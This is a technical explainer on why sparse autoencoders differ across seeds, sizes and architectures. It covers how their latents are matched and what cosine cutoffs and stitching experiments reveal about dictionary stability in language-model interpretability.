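# Why sparse autoencoders of different sizes, seeds and architectures find different latents

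## What is a latent, and what would make a set of latents canonical?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as legal citations or the Arabic script. But when two SAEs are trained on the same data in the same order and differ only in their random starting weights, many entries in the first dictionary have no counterpart in the second. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports that only 30% of entries had a counterpart in the largest language model tested. Dictionaries also differ when the SAEs have different sizes or architectures. How much these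 differences matter depends on what the entries are supposed to be.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The obvious unit for taking a neural network apart is the neuron, and it works badly. In a small one-layer language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a single neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, and the features rarely get in each other's way because only a few are present at once. ("Feature" here means a property that the studied model itself represents.)

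If that's right, a useful dictionary needs more directions than the activation vector has dimensions. But then infinitely many combinations of directions add up to the same vector. Sparsity narrows the choice to combinations that use few directions.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the SAE as an encoder followed by a decoder:

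$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, and $f(x)$ is a list of $N$ numbers, most of which the activation function $\sigma$ sets to zero. Term by term, the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W^{\text{dec}}$. A latent is one entry $i$ of this dictionary. It has an encoder row, which together with a bias decides when the latent fires (that is, when $f_i(x) > 0$) and how strongly, and it has a decoder direction $d_i$, the unit vector that it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The latent belongs to the SAE, whereas the feature, if there is one, belongs to the model under study. Bricken and colleagues, like many others, use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume the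 very thing in dispute.

Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows as $f(x)$ becomes less sparse, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between the two. Some architectures add a small auxiliary term that brings dead latents back into use. The loss doesn't depend on what the latents mean, on what the model later does with the activation, or on any true list of features. If two quite different dictionaries reconstruct equally well at equal sparsity, they have the same loss.

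SAE architectures differ mostly in $\sigma$ and $S$:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty zeroes the encoder's negative outputs and adds the sum of the remaining activations to the loss, which encourages sparsity but also pushes activations below their proper size.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the $b \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $b$ inputs, so one input can use more latents than another; after training, a fixed threshold does the same job.
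- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes whatever falls below it, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

A sparse autoencoder can halve its L1 penalty without changing its reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding decoder directions at unit length.

Dictionary size is the number of latents, $N$. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. The two can vary separately. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents, and L0 stayed between about 35 and 44. The seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so an SAE with a different seed starts from different weights and may end up with different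 ones.

### Why only unordered sets can be compared

Take a trained SAE and exchange latent 3 with latent 7, moving each encoder row, bias and decoder direction together. The reconstruction is a sum over latents, and a sum doesn't care about the order of its terms. In matrix form, for any permutation matrix $P$,

$$(W^{\text{dec}}P^{\top})\,\sigma(PW^{\text{enc}}x + Pb^{\text{enc}}) = W^{\text{dec}}P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}) = W^{\text{dec}}f(x)$$

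The first step holds because $\sigma$ applies the same rule to every latent (in a JumpReLU SAE, each threshold moves with its latent), and the second because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. The sparsity term doesn't change either, so each SAE with $N$ latents is one of $N!$ SAEs that compute the same function and have the same loss, though their weight matrices may look very different. Paulo and Belrose call such a reordered copy a "shuffled" SAE.

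A latent's index is therefore arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Latent 1817 in one and latent 66 in the other both fire on adverbs of frequency such as "often". Any comparison of two SAEs has to treat their latents as unordered sets and first find which ones correspond.

This symmetry doesn't explain the disagreement. If two SAEs differed only in the order of their latents, every latent in one would have an exact partner in the other, and a good pairing procedure would find it. Latents left without a partner after the best available pairing are a real difference between the two sets.

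### Unique, complete, atomic

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is unique if it is the only correct one, so any sound procedure ought to return the same units, though perhaps in a different order. It is complete if it leaves out nothing that the model represents, and atomic if none of its members divides into smaller meaningful parts.

Seed studies test uniqueness by training SAEs with the same data, size and architecture but different seeds, then checking whether they learn the same set of latents. Stitching tests completeness by adding or swapping latents from one SAE into another and measuring the change in reconstruction. If adding a latent from a large SAE improves a small SAE's reconstruction, the small SAE was missing information that the latent captures. Meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another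 SAE, test atomicity. If a meta-SAE can rebuild a decoder direction from a few simpler directions, the original latent was probably not atomic.

All of these tests are better for refuting the claim that a set of latents is canonical than for confirming it. Two seeds might find identical latents that omit half of what the model represents, or agree because both runs share a bias of the method. Bricken and colleagues make a similar point when they compare dictionaries from two separately trained transformers. They say agreement suggests that the entries are not artifacts of dictionary learning, or at least that any artifact is consistent.

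Researchers want canonical units mostly for safety. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2022 to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and Chris Olah suggested in 2023 that such a list might let researchers check that "a model will never lie". Paulo and Belrose quote both as expressions of a hope that their experiments cast doubt on. Checking that a model will never lie would require a complete list. Suppose an auditor searches a dictionary for latents to do with deception and finds that none of them fires on a set of worrying prompts. This is much weaker evidence that the model isn't being deceptive if the dictionary lacks the relevant latent, or if a second run with another seed would have found one. Atomicity matters too, because a broad latent for "fiction and pretence" could hide a narrower one that the auditor needed to see.

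More modest uses, such as watching for one known feature or changing a model's behaviour by raising or lowering one latent, need that latent to be reliable but don't need the rest of the list to be final. Bricken and colleagues also mentioned these uses, and they stayed agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features. A January 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, reported that in newer work, too, interpretable features kept appearing, without clear evidence that these were the "true features" or all of them.

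### Feature splitting

The first sign of a problem came from changing the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the same 512 neurons and compared their latents for base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more, a pattern they called feature splitting.

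Of the three latents in the middle dictionary, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to a further digit. This is probably because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a lone digit is followed by a non-digit. The third latent looked random until the researchers noticed it firing on a token that decodes to six spaces. It responds to base64 strings that contain ordinary ASCII text. The splits therefore reflect real differences in the text, and at least some of them also match distinctions that the model makes in its predictions.

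Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning would return some idealised set of features if the dictionary were unlimited in size, and that smaller dictionaries cover roughly the same territory in less detail. On this view, dictionaries of different sizes don't really contradict each other. But in their own examples from mathematical and scientific text, latents both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the refinement does not form a tree.

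The conjecture also assumes that splitting eventually stops at a finest set of separate items. This is believable for base64, but it's much less clear what the finest set would be for a quantity that varies smoothly.

### Features that vary along a curve

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts (as latitude and longitude might be) or parts that never occur together (as breeds of dog might be). A circle that passes this test is one two-dimensional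 feature, which no single latent can represent.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, generalize this idea. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, and a continuous one-to-one map sends each value to a direction in activation space. Together these directions form the feature manifold, which can be a curve or surface. The manifold takes its shape from the set of values, so an interval gives a curve, a circle gives a loop, and seven separate values give seven separate points. After an SAE had isolated the part of GPT-2 Small's activations that concerns years, they found that the years 1900 to 1999 formed a single bending curve in almost perfect calendar order, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99.

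An SAE has to cover such a curve with straight directions. Two latents could supply the two coordinates of a circle's plane, but both would have to fire together to rebuild the points, which would increase the sparsity penalty. Engels and colleagues argue that the SAE will probably learn many latents instead. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show this on a toy problem in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and 4, 8 or 24 latents on points from a circle, and each latent came to fire on one arc. Covering a feature manifold with latents that each fire on one stretch of it is called tiling.

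A little trigonometry shows where a stretch ends. Put the input at angle $\theta$ on a circle of radius 1, and let latent $i$ have an encoder row of length $r$ pointing at angle $\theta_i$, with bias $-b$, where $0 < b < r$. The latent fires when $r\cos(\theta - \theta_i) > b$, which is to say when

$$|\theta - \theta_i| < \arccos(b/r)$$

The direction of a latent's encoder row determines where its arc lies, and the ratio of the bias to the row's length determines how wide the arc is. A cut point is the point on the manifold where one latent stops firing and the next starts. The arcs of neighbouring latents often overlap, and the change from one to the next then covers a short stretch. But when Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary as well as the angle, their SAEs did not tile the manifold, and adding latents soon stopped helping. They don't know which geometry is typical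 of real models.

There is now reason to be careful with the weekday circle, the standard example of all this. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the circle at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open language model. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also tested whether positions between days represent times of day, since Engels and colleagues had found that words like "early" and "late" shift a day towards its neighbours. These shifts were at most about 6 degrees, while adjacent days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven discrete states that happen to sit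 in a circle. If so, the weekdays have natural cut points in the gaps between days, and a dictionary with one latent per day would not be arbitrary. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

The line of years illustrates the worry better. Suppose one SAE has a latent that fires from 1914 to 1945 and another has one that fires from 1920 to 1950. Both ranges are sensible and they largely overlap, but the latents don't quite match. In real dictionaries, latents don't always cover one continuous stretch. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five SAE architectures on Llama 3.1 8B. They found some latents that carry information about the decade and others that follow the last digit of the year, which fire once every ten years and so have cut points throughout the century.

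If no place on the curve is better to cut than another, the cuts may be arbitrary, and two training runs could represent the same years equally well with latents that don't match. Bhalla and colleagues propose this as one reason SAE dictionaries are unstable, since several tilings can cover the same manifold and different starting weights may lead to different but equally valid ones.

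## How are the latents of two dictionaries matched?

Whether a latent for 1914 to 1945 counts as the same as one for 1920 to 1950 depends on the matching rule, and a figure like "30% of latents have a counterpart" means little until the rule is known. Most rules start from the cosine similarity between decoder directions. These directions have unit length, so the cosine between latent $i$ of SAE A and latent $j$ of SAE B is a dot product:

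$$C_{ij} = d_i^A \cdot d_j^B$$

The cosine similarity between the directions that two latents add to the reconstruction is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. Two dictionaries with $N$ latents each give an $N \times N$ table of cosines, and a matching rule picks pairs from this table.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one assignment

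The simplest rule pairs each latent in A with whichever latent in B has the highest cosine with it. Averaging these cosines gives the mean maximum cosine similarity:

$$\text{MMCS}(A,B) = \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i} \max_j C_{ij}$$

This takes little compute and works for dictionaries of different sizes, such as the ones Leask and colleagues compared. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, uses the same average to measure stability across seeds.

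The drawback is that several latents in A can end up with the same partner in B. Paulo and Belrose therefore prefer a one-to-one assignment, which is the permutation $\pi$ with the largest total cosine:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i} C_{i,\pi(i)}$$

There are too many permutations ($N!$) to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows as $N^3$. This is still slow for large dictionaries. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), comparing two dictionaries of 65,536 latents took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

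Here is an example with three latents in each dictionary, where rows are latents of A and columns are latents of B:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.10 & 0.20 \\ 0.80 & 0.30 & 0.75 \\ 0.05 & 0.65 & 0.20 \end{pmatrix}$$

The nearest-neighbour rule matches A1 to B1 (cosine 0.95), A2 also to B1 (0.80), and A3 to B2 (0.65). The mean is 0.80, and B3 has no partner. The one-to-one assignment can use B1 only once, so it matches A2 to B3 (0.75) and keeps the other two pairs. Its mean is 0.783, the highest of any permutation, and the next highest is 0.55. If a match requires a cosine above 0.7, both rules give two matches, but with different partners for A2.

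The nearest-neighbour mean is always at least as high as the assignment mean, because each latent is matched to the most similar latent in the other dictionary. It also depends on the direction of comparison. Starting from B, the nearest neighbours are A1, A3 and A2, all different, and the mean is 0.783.

The choice between these rules matters very little for SAEs of equal size. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matched latents with maximum cosine as with the Hungarian algorithm. Most latents had the same cosine under both rules, and the exceptions were latents whose nearest neighbour was already matched to another latent. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents matched by both rules made up 97.8% of those matched by at least one.

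One-to-one matching can understate the similarity of dictionaries of different sizes. If B has eight times as many latents as A, seven eighths of B's latents will have no partner, however similar the dictionaries are. If one base64 latent in A has split into three in B, only one of the three can be paired with the original.

### Counts, averages and probabilities

Many SAEs begin training with the decoder as a transposed copy of the encoder, but the two can drift apart. Paulo and Belrose therefore compute one assignment from the decoder directions and another from the encoder rows $e_i$. They count latents $i$ and $j$ as shared only if

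$$\pi_{\text{dec}}(i) = \pi_{\text{enc}}(i) = j, \qquad \cos(d_i^A, d_j^B) > 0.7, \qquad \cos(e_i^A, e_j^B) > 0.7$$

Suppose that in the example the encoder rows paired A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. Then only A1 and B1 could count as shared, although A2 and B3 have a decoder cosine of 0.75. But in the main pair of SAEs that Paulo and Belrose studied, the average cosine was 0.72 where the two assignments agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed, so most pairs that fail the agreement test would probably fail the cosine test too. The label still matters when reading results. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports separate figures for "shared" latents, which satisfy this strict rule, and "paired" latents, which only need a nearest neighbour above 0.7.

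Song and colleagues avoid a cutoff altogether. Their Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC) is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one matching:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|d_i^A\cdot d_j^B|}{\|d_i^A\|\,\|d_j^B\|}$$

Here $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings and $n$ is the dictionary size. With more than two runs, the score is the average over all pairs of runs. Dividing by the lengths makes the score independent of how the SAE scales its decoder directions. When researchers generate the data themselves, they know the true directions and can replace B with the true dictionary, which gives the ground-truth version, GT-MCC.

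In the three-latent example, PW-MCC is 0.783. PW-MCC is an average, so it doesn't determine the share of latents that match. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1.0 and half have 0.6, PW-MCC is 0.8 and half the latents match at a cutoff of 0.7. If every pair has a cosine of 0.8, PW-MCC is still 0.8, but all the latents match. A PW-MCC of 0.80 in one paper therefore can't be compared directly with a shared fraction of 30% in another.

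Taking the absolute value can also produce wrong matches, because it gives a perfect score to a pair in which one latent adds $d$ and the other adds $-d$. In most SAEs, activations can't be negative, so these latents push the reconstruction in opposite directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites earlier work that often found such opposites within a single trained dictionary. If both dictionaries contain $d$ and $-d$, the correct and swapped pairings get the same score, so the list of pairs may be wrong even though the average is unaffected.

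Comparing two runs gives only a yes or no for each latent. Gerasimov and colleagues instead train many SAEs and estimate a reappearance probability for each latent. They choose one SAE as the anchor, numbered 0, and count how many of the $K$ others contain a latent with a cosine of at least $\theta$:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\right)\ge\theta\right\}$$

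The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is normally 0.7. A latent is stable if $\hat{p}_i \ge 0.95$ and unstable if $\hat{p}_i \le 0.05$. The main experiment used 96 SAEs, so a stable latent has a counterpart in at least 91 of the other 95, and an unstable one in at most 4. The standard error of $\hat{p}_i$ is then at most about 0.05. With a single comparison run, $\hat{p}_i$ could only be 0 or 1, so a latent that reappears half the time would look as if it always or never reappeared.

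### Same direction, different inputs

Two latents can share a decoder direction and still fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, shows this with a deliberately broken copy of an SAE. Li shuffles the encoder rows and their biases among the latents but leaves the decoder directions in place. Every latent in the original still has a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but the two fire on different inputs. Li then removes a latent's contribution from the activations of a vision model, does the same with its partner, and compares the changes in the model's output. None of these pairs has matching effects. No sensible training run would produce such an SAE, so we still need to know how much matched latents in trained SAEs differ in the inputs they fire on.

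Bricken and colleagues compared latents by their activations for this reason. Leask and colleagues chose decoder cosine because it takes less compute and captures a latent's effect on the reconstruction. They also checked it against activation similarity on two GPT-2 dictionaries, with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, a linear fit on one measure explained 87% of the variance in the other (R² = 0.87). This is good support for using decoder cosine on these SAEs, but they are very small by current standards, and the check doesn't measure how well the full sets of active latents agree on a given input.

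Nelson and colleagues measure this second kind of agreement, which they call code consistency. A code is the list of activations $f(x)$ for one input. They match the two dictionaries by decoder cosine, reorder the second code accordingly, and compare which latents are active. If $S_A(x)$ and $S_B(x)$ are the sets of active latents after reordering, then

$$\text{IoU}(x) = \frac{|S_A(x)\cap S_B(x)|}{|S_A(x)\cup S_B(x)|}$$

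They also report the distance $\|f_A(x) - \Pi f_B(x)\|_2$, divided by the average length of the codes, where $\Pi$ reorders the latents of $B$. This distance accounts for how strongly each latent fires.

For TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active per input, the mean decoder cosine was 0.813 but the mean IoU was only 0.398, which means that about 23 of the 40 active latents are the same. Some of this gap comes from latents that had no good match, since the average includes every pair. The TopK rule probably adds to it. A latent fires only if its activation is among the 40 largest, so two latents with the same direction can fire on different inputs because the other latents in their dictionaries differ. A higher decoder cosine doesn't always come with a higher IoU. Of two modified SAEs trained on a vision model, the one with the lower decoder cosine (0.846 against 0.862)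 had the higher IoU (0.585 against 0.524).

Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough to fix the codes. Their theorem says that there are dictionaries for which any continuous sparse encoder has a rival with the same reconstruction accuracy that activates different latents on some inputs. A small example shows how this can happen. Take a dictionary that contains four unit directions:

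$$(0.8,\,0.6,\,0),\quad (0.8,\,-0.6,\,0),\quad (0.8,\,0,\,0.6),\quad (0.8,\,0,\,-0.6)$$

The first two add up to $(1.6, 0, 0)$, and so do the last two. An SAE can reconstruct that point perfectly with either pair, using the same number of active latents and the same total activation. Two SAEs with identical decoders could therefore have no active latents in common on this input. The theorem only establishes that such dictionaries exist, so the evidence for the claim about real dictionaries has to come from the measurements above.

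There is some evidence that the encoder is partly to blame. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated synthetic activations from a known dictionary of 3,072 directions and trained a ReLU SAE on them. The SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, with a mean cosine of 0.983, while the correlation between its activations and the true ones was 0.833. When they kept the learned directions and optimised the activations separately for each input, the correlation rose to 0.975. The directions were fine, and the encoder was using them badly. (Choi and colleagues call this correlation "MCC", which is unfortunate, because Song and colleagues use the same letters for a score that involves only decoder directions.)

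Li has a formula that puts direction and firing together. Let $z_i$ and $z_j$ be the activations of two matched latents across many inputs. Take the squared difference between what they add to the activation vectors, and divide by the squared size of what latent $i$ adds:

$$\frac{\sum\|z_i d_i - z_j d_j\|^2}{\sum\|z_i d_i\|^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and $r$ is the overall strength of latent $j$'s activations relative to latent $i$'s. The error is zero only if all three equal 1. If the directions are identical and the strengths are equal but $\rho = 0.5$, the error is 1, the same as for a partner that never fires.

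### Why 0.7?

Counting shared latents requires a cutoff, usually a cosine similarity of 0.7. Chance alone would almost never produce such a match. Among $N$ random directions in $n$ dimensions, the one closest to a given direction has a cosine similarity of roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$, which is about 0.16 for 32,768 latents in the 768 dimensions of Pythia 160M. But a cosine similarity of 0.7 still corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two latents that meet the cutoff can be far from identical.

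Leask and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.7 for their GPT-2 SAEs and at 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, after exploring the data. A latent whose nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.5 would therefore count as new for GPT-2 but not for Gemma 2 2B. Gerasimov and colleagues reused Leask and colleagues' cutoff of 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose have a better argument for a cutoff somewhere in this region. Their matched cosines fall into two clusters, close counterparts and nearly unrelated pairs, so a cutoff between them misplaces relatively few latents. Their examples are consistent with this. Two latents with a similarity of 0.75 both fire on percent signs, while at 0.44 a latent for abbreviations in legal citations is paired with one for punctuation. However, they selected these examples to show that both latents in a pair have good explanations above 0.7 and to give a contrast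 below it, so the examples don't show where the cutoff belongs.

Song and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the explanations of matched latents were. The average rating was 4.12 for pairs with cosines between 0.336 and 0.580, and 8.28 for pairs with cosines above 0.580. Pairs with higher cosines therefore tend to be closer in meaning, but the top group covers far too wide a range to support 0.7 in particular as a threshold.

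By Li's formula, 0.7 seems lenient for swapping one latent for another. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, which occurs at $r = c\rho$. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore have an error of at least 0.51, even if their activations are perfectly proportional. Li accepts an error of up to 0.25, which requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.87. This limit is also a choice, but a researcher could actually interchange the pairs that meet it on the model's output. Across three vision settings, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs met it. The cutoffs that best predicted which pairs would meet it were 0.96 for the decoder cosine and 0.71 for the encoder cosine. They were fitted on a separate setting and were wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs. Li's SAEs had between 76 and 552 latents active at once, more than is typical for language models, so I would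 not assume these exact numbers hold there.

A hard cutoff also exaggerates small differences. With a cutoff of 0.7, a latent whose best cosine is 0.69 in every other run has a reappearance probability of 0, and one at 0.71 has a probability of 1. In the three-latent example, a cutoff of 0.6 gives three matches under both rules, and a cutoff of 0.9 gives one. At 0.78, nearest neighbour gives two matches and the assignment gives one. Match counts are especially sensitive to the cutoff for latents that tile a curve, because the cosine between neighbours depends on how finely the dictionary divides the curve.

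Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter cutoff lowered the share of stable latents and raised the share of unstable ones for every architecture they tried, but didn't change the order of the architectures. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the size and membership of their stable and unstable sets depend on the cutoff. Claims that one kind of SAE is more reproducible than another are therefore safer than any particular percentage.

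Reporting more than one number takes almost no extra work once the matching is done. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, reports the mean and median cosine similarity of the matches and the share above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also compares every score with the value that random dictionaries would get. For SAEs trained with little compute on stored activations, reconstruction could appear converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of that random baseline.

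## What does a larger dictionary add to a smaller one?

Counting matches shows how many latents two dictionaries share, but not whether the unmatched latents represent anything the other dictionary lacks. A larger dictionary could use its extra latents to represent in more detail what the smaller one already covers, as Bricken and colleagues' base64 latents suggest, or to represent things the smaller one leaves out. For example, in 2024 Anthropic researchers found that a larger SAE had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. Leask and colleagues developed stitching to tell these two cases apart.

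### Adding one latent

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum over latents, so a researcher can build a hybrid by summing over some latents from each SAE. Let $L_0$ be the set of latents kept from the smaller SAE and $L_1$ the set taken from the larger one. The hybrid's output is

$$\hat{x} = \alpha b_0 + (1-\alpha)\, b_1 + \sum_{i\in L_0} f_{0,i}(x)\, d_{0,i} + \sum_{j\in L_1} f_{1,j}(x)\, d_{1,j}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|L_0|}{|L_0|+|L_1|}$$

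where $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the two decoder biases. A borrowed latent keeps its own encoder row, so it fires on the same inputs and with the same strength as before. The mixing of biases hardly matters. The biases of the GPT-2 SAEs had cosines of at least 0.997 with each other, and exchanging them had a negligible effect on the error.

The basic test keeps all of the smaller SAE and adds a single latent from the larger one. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that the smaller SAE fails to reconstruct, and let the new latent add $a\,d$, where $d$ has unit length. Ignoring the tiny shift in bias, the squared error changes by

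$$\|r - a\,d\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = a^2 - 2a\,(r\cdot d)$$

If the smaller SAE already supplies a fraction $q$ of what the latent would add, then $r\cdot d = (1-q)\,a$ and the error changes by $(2q-1)\,a^2$. The error falls by $a^2$ if the latent's content is entirely missing from the smaller SAE ($q=0$), and rises by $a^2$ if it is fully present ($q=1$), because the hybrid then counts the same content twice. The change is zero at $q = 1/2$, so a fall in error means that the smaller SAE was missing more than half of what the latent supplies, averaged over inputs, though it may still have supplied some of it.

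Leask and colleagues distinguish novel latents in the larger SAE, which add information the smaller SAE lacks, from reconstruction latents, which overlap with what the smaller SAE already represents.

One novel latent in an SAE with 1,536 latents, trained on GPT-2 Small, fires on the phrase "make sure". The SAE with 768 latents has nothing close to it. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by Bussmann and Leask on the same experiments, lists its nearest neighbours there: a latent for "suggest", "note" and "report" (cosine 0.352), one for "surely" and "no doubt" (0.301), and one for "protect" and "security" (0.299). On inputs where the "make sure" latent doesn't fire, the mean squared error is 2.225 for the larger SAE and 2.703 for the smaller. On inputs where it fires, the errors are 2.518 and 3.292, an increase of 0.293 for the larger SAE and 0.589 for the smaller. Adding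 the latent to the smaller SAE is a more direct test, since other latents that only the larger SAE has may fire on the same inputs and explain part of the gap.

Other latents barely change between the two sizes. Each SAE has a latent that fires strongly on the word "with", and the two latents' decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

### A cosine threshold in place of the test

Testing every combination of latents would take far too much computing, so Leask and colleagues classify latents by decoder cosine. A latent $i$ in the larger SAE counts as novel if

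$$\max_j \cos(d_{1,i},\, d_{0,j}) < \theta$$

and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. Their cutoffs of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B are roughly where most latents switch from lowering the error to raising it.

Bussmann and Leask describe the 0.7 threshold as somewhat arbitrary, but a simple case gives a reason for it. Suppose the smaller SAE has only one relevant latent, with cosine $c$ to the new one, and this latent fires at the strength that fits best. It then supplies a fraction $q = c^2$ of what the new latent would add, which reaches one half at $c = \sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.707$. By the same argument, the Gemma threshold of 0.4 looks strange, because one latent at that cosine supplies only 16%. Three such latents at right angles to each other would supply 48%, so perhaps the smaller Gemma SAE tends to spread the same content over several latents.

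For the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, Bussmann and Leask also ran the direct test on every latent, which makes it possible to check the threshold:

| Latents of the 1,536-latent SAE | Error falls when added | Error rises when added |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine at most 0.7 (657 latents) | 628 | 29 |
| Highest cosine above 0.7 (879 latents) | 281 | 598 |

Almost all low-cosine latents (96%) lower the error, but so do 32% of high-cosine ones, so a low cosine is a much more reliable sign that a latent will help than a high cosine is that it's redundant. The cosine rule classes 43% of the larger dictionary as novel, and the direct test classes 59% as novel. The post's opening summary gives 35%, which doesn't agree with its own count for this pair. Some of the 281 high-cosine latents that lower the error probably have a partner that points in a similar direction but fires on different inputs.

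The cosine rule can also make the opposite mistake, labelling a latent novel when the smaller SAE can already rebuild it exactly. For example, an equal mixture of three perpendicular directions from the smaller SAE has a cosine of only 0.577 with each. Adding such a latent to the smaller SAE would raise the reconstruction error. Only 29 low-cosine latents raised it, so this mistake was rare between dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents. It could be more common between dictionaries that differ more in size.

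### From 768 latents to 98,304

Leask and colleagues trained their eight GPT-2 SAEs on the layer 8 residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. They trained each one on 300 million tokens of text, with the same sparsity penalty.

| Dictionary size | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
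| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Each doubling of the dictionary lowers the error, but by less and less, from 0.50 for the first doubling to 0.07 for the last. Some of the early improvement comes with a higher L0, meaning those SAEs also use more latents per input. From 6,144 latents onwards, L0 hardly changes but the error still falls from 1.63 to 1.14, so that part of the improvement has to come from better latents. When the researchers replaced GPT-2's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the smallest SAE preserved 91.5% of the model's next-word performance, measured against setting the activations to zero, and the largest preserved 98.0%.

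Lower error did not reliably make individual latents more useful. Leask and colleagues tried to predict properties such as a review's sentiment from the single best latent, and the effect of dictionary size varied across the eight datasets they used. In a second test, they deleted up to 50 latents tied to one concept and checked whether this left other concepts intact. Scores on this test generally declined as the dictionary grew. They recommend trying several sizes and picking the one that suits the task.

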